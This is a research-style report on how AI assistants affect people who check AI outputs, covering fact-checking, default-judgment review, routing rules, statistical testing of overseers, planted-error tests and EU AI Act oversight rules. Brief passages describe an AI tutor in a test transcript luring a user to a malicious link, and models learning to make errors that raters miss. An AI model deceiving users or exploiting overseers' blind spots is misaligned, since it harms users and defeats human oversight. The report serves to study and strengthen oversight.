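Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on questions where the AI was least confident. Some participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. For others, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts and answered those it was confident about. The participants answered the rest, and GPT-5-mini combined all the answers into a final one.

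| Correct on 122 low-confidence questions | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| AI's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Question split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The top two answers helped mainly where the AI was right, raising accuracy by 17.4 points there and by 5.3 points where it was wrong. People with this help were about as accurate as the AI alone, which was right on 37.7% of the questions. Xu and colleagues see the uneven gains as a sign of over-reliance, but accuracy did not fall where the AI was wrong, and the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

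More worryingly, when the AI was wrong, their participants still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They were right in only 22% of those cases, compared with about 29% when they rejected the suggestions.

Splitting questions into parts seemed to help when an answer depended on several separate facts. Majority accuracy rose from 45% to 55% on 20 such questions, but it fell from 50% to 8% on 12 graduate-level science questions. Both samples are too small to give reliable figures.

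The final answers to all 17 deception questions were wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten questions about gardening, such as how to remove weeds, and never asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Guessing "yes" or "no" would have got about half of the 17 right, so the final answers probably did not address the original question. This suggests that splitting tasks this way is risky, though instructions that kept the original question in view might work better.

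### Checking default judgments

Assistance had a more clearly positive effect in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, published in July 2026. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles review up to 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year, and have about four minutes for each. The researchers audited 188 requests that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a default judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award and 32% needed corrections before being granted.

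The researchers used GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the papers prove the date of the last payment. It gives a recommendation and an explanation for each one, with quotations linked to the relevant page. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students had up to ten minutes to review each case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, and analysed 204 case reviews from each group.

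Students with the assistant were right on 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements, a relative improvement of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time. The published results for each requirement imply these totals:

| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 88.4% | 93.7% |
| Defects found, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Valid requirements wrongly rejected, out of 1,339 | about 144 | about 76 |

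Average accuracy is a poor measure here because only about 6% of the requirements had a defect. A student who approved everything would have been right 93.8% of the time and missed every defect. The counts of missed defects and false alarms are more informative, and both fell. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The evidence that students missed fewer defects is weaker because it rests mainly on one requirement, where detections rose from 11 to 17 out of 18.

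The gains outweighed the over-reliance partly because the assistant was right on about 93% of requirements and so gave few wrong recommendations. Google DeepMind's full output also combined verdicts with quotations, but raters used it on sentences where the AI was right only 60.5% of the time.

The assistant's advice was also easy to check. Students could confirm a quoted payment date in seconds instead of searching a 55-page file for it. Accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on the requirement about the last payment and from 86% to 95% on one about the amount owed, both of which require searching several pages of evidence. Accuracy barely changed, from 90% to 91%, on whether the request matched the original complaint, which students could check by looking in one or two places. But every assisted student saw both recommendations and quotations, so the experiment cannot show how much the quotations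 contributed.

The students with the assistant were about 1 point more accurate than the assistant alone. This would be complementarity if the difference were real, but it was not statistically significant.

### Crowd workers and experts

Most of the people in these experiments were crowd workers. Jain and colleagues selected raters for general competence, not for skill at checking facts. Xu and colleagues' participants had experience evaluating AI models but were not experts in the questions' subjects. The law students had relevant training but were new to debt cases, while court staff may have handled hundreds.

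Experts could respond to the same help quite differently. They are right more often without help, so wrong advice could change more of their correct answers, but they may also be better at recognising it. Xu and colleagues expect that using experts could change the results most on questions that require specialist knowledge, such as graduate-level science.

People's own knowledge may also explain some earlier successes. *Confirmation bias* re-examined an experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people alone. On the general-knowledge questions, participants did worse when they talked with the model for longer. Some of their success may have come from answering questions themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they did not. This strategy works only while people know things that the model does not, so the advantage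 should shrink as models improve.

Studies of experts also need an even more reliable source of correct answers. Trained fact-checkers could provide correct answers for the Google DeepMind sentences, but Jain and colleagues expect such answers to become harder to obtain as AI improves. For default judgments, the researchers are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, which could show whether experienced staff benefit as much as the students did and whether they check the assistant less carefully as they get used to it.

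## Choosing which overseers to assist, with what and on which cases

An organisation that has people check an AI's work can give them different kinds of help, withhold help, or let a second AI decide some cases alone. It will probably gain more by matching the help to the case than by choosing which people to help, because measuring the effect of assistance on one person to within a few points takes about 2,000 judgments. Unlike radiologists, people overseeing an AI also face the risk that their assistant misses the same errors as the AI under review, so good results on test cases may not carry over to real ones.

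### Four options for each case

Here the reviewed model is the AI whose work needs checking, and the assistant is the AI that helps check it. For each case, the organisation can let the assistant decide, have a person decide alone, show the person the evidence the assistant found, or show them both the evidence and the assistant's verdict.

To choose between them, the organisation needs to know how often the assistant is right on that kind of case, how people respond when it is right and when it is wrong, and how serious each kind of error is. The Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues measured the first two on 280 difficult sentences. The table's first row combines these measurements. The other rows show what would happen if the assistant were right more often and people responded to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment.

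| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant alone | Person alone | Person with evidence | Person with evidence, reasoning and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.5% (actual) | 60.5% | 67% | 73% | 70% |
| 75% | 75% | 69% | 75.5% | 75.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | 78% | 82% |

On these figures, showing the verdict is the best of the four options only if the assistant's accuracy is between about 74% and 76%. Below that range, showing the evidence alone is better, and above it, the assistant does better without the person. But if a person must decide every case, showing the verdict is best whenever the assistant's accuracy is above about 74%. These thresholds are uncertain because they rest on about 70 raters per condition and people may respond differently to a better assistant.

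Errors in oversight are rarely equally bad, but the table weights them equally. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are unsafe. With one kind of help, an overseer misses 4 of them and wrongly rejects 5 safe outputs. With another, the overseer misses 2 and wrongly rejects 10. The first kind leads to fewer errors, 9 instead of 12. But if a miss is five times as bad as a wrong rejection, the first kind is worse, with a weighted total of 25 instead of 20. An organisation therefore has to measure the two error rates separately, and also account for the overseer's time.

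### Measuring how people respond

Testing every possible rule for assigning cases would take too long. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) instead measured how often people are right at each level of AI confidence, then used the resulting curve to predict how well any rule would work.

In the first stage, 1,501 US adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have reached by always following the AI.

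The averages were similar, but there were large differences between cases. When the AI's estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, well above the 50% expected from the AI alone. When the AI was more confident, with an estimate below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. The best rule was therefore to let the AI decide those cases and have people decide the rest.

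In a second stage, the researchers tested five rules on new participants, and the results were all within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimate on the rest made no detectable difference. When people decided every case, seeing the estimate made them significantly more accurate. A three-level version of the estimate worked about as well as the exact figure.

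With chest X-rays, routing also sent few cases to assisted radiologists. But uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate, while they made little difference to the people checking statements. An organisation would need to measure the curve for its own overseers and tasks. It could also measure separate curves for different groups, such as new and experienced staff, if it had enough judgments from each.

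### What it takes to test one overseer

Suppose an overseer who is about 80% accurate judges 100 cases with the assistant and 100 different cases without it. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends about 11 points on either side of the result. If the overseer scores 5 points higher with the assistant, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16.

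The number of cases needed per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, at the usual 5% significance level, is:

n = 7.85 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2/d²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

| True effect | Cases per condition | Hours for both conditions, at 4 minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 250 | 33 |
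| 5 points | about 1,000 | 134 |
| 3 points | about 2,800 | 372 |

A test needs fewer cases if the overseer judges each one twice, once with the assistant and once without. If the overseer's answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse on 15% of cases, about 470 cases would be enough to detect a 5-point difference in accuracy. But the overseer might remember the cases, so the two rounds should be weeks apart.

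Over-reliance is even harder to measure in one person. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, 100 assisted cases include only about ten with wrong advice. If an overseer gets half of those ten right, the standard error of that score is about 16 percentage points. Researchers can deliberately add wrong advice and then weight the results by how often the assistant is wrong in practice. However, an overseer who sees many errors during a test may trust the assistant less than they would at work.

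A test that shows very little about how any one overseer responds to assistance can measure the group's average response much more precisely. If 20 overseers each judge 100 cases per condition, the average effect has a standard error of about 1.4 points, even if the true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points across overseers.

### Why a measured loss of 10 points may mean a loss of 2

An organisation that tests many overseers will find some who seem to do much worse with the assistant, and bad luck will explain part of most of these results. Shrinking each result toward the group's average corrects for this. Suppose the true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, or a variance of 9. With 100 cases per condition, the noise in each test has a variance of 5.7², or about 32. Only 9/(9 + 32) = 22% of the variation in results then comes from real differences between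 overseers. If one overseer scores 10 points lower with the assistant, the best estimate of the true effect is 22% of that, a loss of 2.2 points, and there is still about a 20% chance that the assistant helps them.

The best estimate also depends on the group's average. If the assistant helped people by 3 points on average, the estimate for the same overseer would be 3 − 0.22 × 13, or about zero.

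These figures also show how much an organisation could gain by testing everyone and giving the assistant only to those who score higher with it than without it. In the table, true effects are assumed to average zero and follow a bell curve.

| Standard deviation of true effects | Best estimate after a measured loss of 10 points | Average gain from selecting people after 100 cases per condition | Average gain from selecting them perfectly |
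|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −0.3 | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 3 points | −2.2 | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 points | −7.6 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |

Selecting people is therefore worthwhile only if they differ greatly. Using traits that are quicker to measure does not solve the problem, because a difference of one standard deviation in either of Martin's two predictors was associated with a difference of less than a point in radiologists' gains from AI assistance.

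### People, help or routing

Changing the form of help affects everyone, and a single group experiment can test the change. In Jain and colleagues' second wave, for example, raters who saw only the evidence were significantly more accurate on the difficult sentences than raters without help. The form of help is therefore a good place to start when a person must decide every case, or when nobody can tell in advance which cases the assistant will get wrong.

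Alex Moehring, one of the researchers behind the X-ray and fact-checking experiments, told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy about two longer-term ways to improve AI assistance. One is to train people to combine probabilities correctly. The other is to train the AI on information that people are not already using, even if this makes it less accurate on its own. Its advice would then overlap less with what the person already knows, so double-counting would do less harm.

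Routing is the better choice when the assistant's confidence reliably separates its right answers from its wrong ones and people outperform it on the uncertain cases. Both conditions held in the fact-checking tasks, but neither generally held in Xu and colleagues' test on nine kinds of question, where routing gained only 0.4 points. They estimated that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small. Routing also requires the organisation to let an AI decide some cases with no human check, which may be unacceptable if oversight is meant to guard against AI failures.

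Choosing which people to assist makes most sense when a small team judges thousands of cases a year and someone later establishes the right answers, because results then accumulate without a special test.

It is much easier to choose overseers for their skill than for how much they gain from AI. An accuracy score from 100 unaided cases has a standard error of 4 points. If people's true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 8 points, 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences in skill. Radiologists who were more accurate alone were generally also more accurate with the AI. An organisation with limited time for testing might therefore do better to find its most accurate overseers and give them all the same help.

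### Testing overseers with planted errors

All these calculations need correct answers, which are often unavailable when the work comes from an AI. If nobody can reliably tell whether a long research report or a large software change is sound, nobody can score the overseer who approved it. Researchers can get around this by planting errors, as OpenAI did with bugs for CriticGPT and Anthropic did with dangerous commands for Claude Code. A test of an assistant could work like this:

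1. Specialists check a set of the reviewed model's outputs and set aside those that seem sound.
2. They plant one realistic fault in some of these outputs.
3. The researchers run the assistant on all of them and record which faults it flags.
4. Overseers judge the outputs, with the assistant or without it, at random.
5. The researchers count missed faults and false alarms separately, and split the misses by whether the assistant had flagged the fault.

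The last step matters because the assistant's effect depends on how many real faults it finds. Suppose an overseer catches 60% of faults alone. With the assistant, the overseer catches 90% of the faults the assistant flags but only 40% of those it misses, because the overseer searches less. If the assistant flags 80% of the planted faults, the overseer's detection rate rises by 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 = 20 points. With the same overseer and assistant, the rate falls by 5 points if the assistant flags only 30% of the faults that the reviewed model makes in practice.

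Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. They may also be too common. A person who knows that half of the outputs are faulty will search more carefully than one who expects one in a hundred to be. Anthropic kept its test realistic by planting one dangerous command per session, but this gave only one result per tester, which is enough to measure a group's performance but not to compare individuals. If faults appeared in 1% of cases, an overseer would have to judge 10,000 cases to see 100 faults.

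Some outputs without a planted fault may contain real errors that the specialists missed, and an overseer who finds one will seem to have raised a false alarm. The researchers should therefore re-examine every apparent false alarm before scoring it.

### When the assistant shares the reviewed model's blind spots

An assistant might catch few of the reviewed model's faults because it would have made the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how similar language models' mistakes are. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers created a measure that allows for this, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

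CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would choose the same option on a multiple-choice question if each picked at random according to its probabilities. Expected agreement is what that chance would be if each model kept its accuracy but their answers were otherwise unrelated. A CAPA of 0 means they agree no more than expected, and 1 means they agree perfectly.

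For example, suppose each of two models gives the right answer an average probability of 80% on questions with four options. Unrelated models would both choose the right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so expected agreement is 65.3%. If observed agreement is 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. CAPA counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they match, so it detects shared misconceptions better than error consistency, an older measure that counts any two wrong answers as agreement.

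In one study, nine models judged whether 39 models' written answers were correct, without seeing the right answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for the answering models' accuracy (correlations from 0.35 to 0.65). One judge from the Qwen family judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

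Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. Spiro's forecasting study also found similar errors across companies' models. Using another company's model as the assistant may therefore offer less protection against shared mistakes than it seems to.

These results show that an assistant's accuracy on general tests is a poor guide to how many of a particular model's errors it will catch. They do not show how much shared errors harm human overseers. Nobody in the experiment used the judges' advice, and the judges were models from 2024 answering exam-style questions. The findings are also correlations, since the researchers had no way to make one model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

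An organisation can test candidate assistants by collecting known errors from the reviewed model and counting how many each assistant flags. A less accurate assistant may be the better choice if it catches more of the errors that people miss. Being different is not enough, however, because an assistant can differ by being wrong about things that everyone else gets right.

### When training has made errors harder to see

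Developers train models on human ratings, so the errors that survive may be the ones raters do not notice.

Suppose an early model makes 100 errors in a set of answers and raters catch 70 of them. Training then removes 63 of those 70 but none of the 30 that raters missed. The new model makes 37 errors, but the same raters would catch 7 of them, so their detection rate would fall from 70% to 19% even though their skill had not changed. Testing the raters on errors planted by people or taken from the earlier model would not reveal this fall.

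If raters used an assistant during training, the remaining errors would tend to be ones that both the raters and the assistant missed. The organisation could reserve a different assistant, or a panel of specialists, for testing only. The organisation would then have some chance of finding errors that the model had learned to make in ways its usual raters don't notice, whether or not the model was trying to deceive them.

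### How well the safeguards work

Having reviewers judge each case before they see the AI's advice is a popular safeguard, but the evidence for it is mixed. Jain and colleagues cite research in which making people decide first reduced over-reliance. But in the Milan mammography experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice about as often whether or not they judged the case first, and Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order of chest X-ray readings affected the quality of the readings. Recording a first answer is still useful because it shows when advice changed a reviewer's mind.

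There is only weak evidence that giving overseers feedback on accuracy helps. Across earlier experiments, human-AI teams tended to do better when participants learned the right answers, but this was only a correlation. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, participants saw the right answer after every statement, next to their own estimate and the AI's. They still gave the AI too little weight, almost entirely because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. The feedback may have reduced this problem without removing it, but there was no group without feedback to compare against. Participants also had only thirty statements to learn from. It might help more to give overseers a summary of how often they were right when they disagreed with the assistant, but none of these experiments tested that.

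Regular unaided cases could protect against the kind of skill loss that researchers suspect in colonoscopy, but no experiment has shown that they do. The Polish endoscopists already worked without AI on some days, and their unaided detection rate fell anyway. The stronger argument for unaided cases is that they let the organisation compare an overseer's judgments with and without the assistant. An overseer who judges 200 cases a week and does 10% of them unaided will have about 1,000 unaided judgments after a year. To make the comparison fair, the organisation should choose those cases at random and score them the same way as the assisted ones.

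Retesting after a change has the best support, because several studies found that the best arrangement had changed. In Google DeepMind's third wave, help that included verdicts and confidence lowered the accuracy of more practised raters. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best rule would send far fewer statements to people and have almost the same accuracy as the AI alone.

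The researchers made this estimate without retesting anyone. They assumed that people would respond to an 80% estimate from the new model as they had to one from the old model, and that only the frequency of each estimate would change. An organisation could use the same method for a quick update, then check the assumption on a small sample. It should also retest when the model under review changes, even if the assistant and overseers stay the same, because the replacement may make different errors.

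### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring and policing. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on them automatically or too much, which it calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

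These rules do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, set these dates. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, most systems already in use by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

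Awareness alone may not achieve much. Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the assistant's evidence and summaries could mislead them, and told them its verdicts could be wrong. The raters still over-relied on it when they saw its reasoning and verdicts. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. Article 14 also does not mention automation neglect, although both the radiologists and the people checking statements seem to have given AI predictions too little weight.

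The article has a more concrete rule for AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before an organisation acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. This protects against one person's carelessness but is less effective when the AI makes a wrong match look convincing, because both people may start from that same match.
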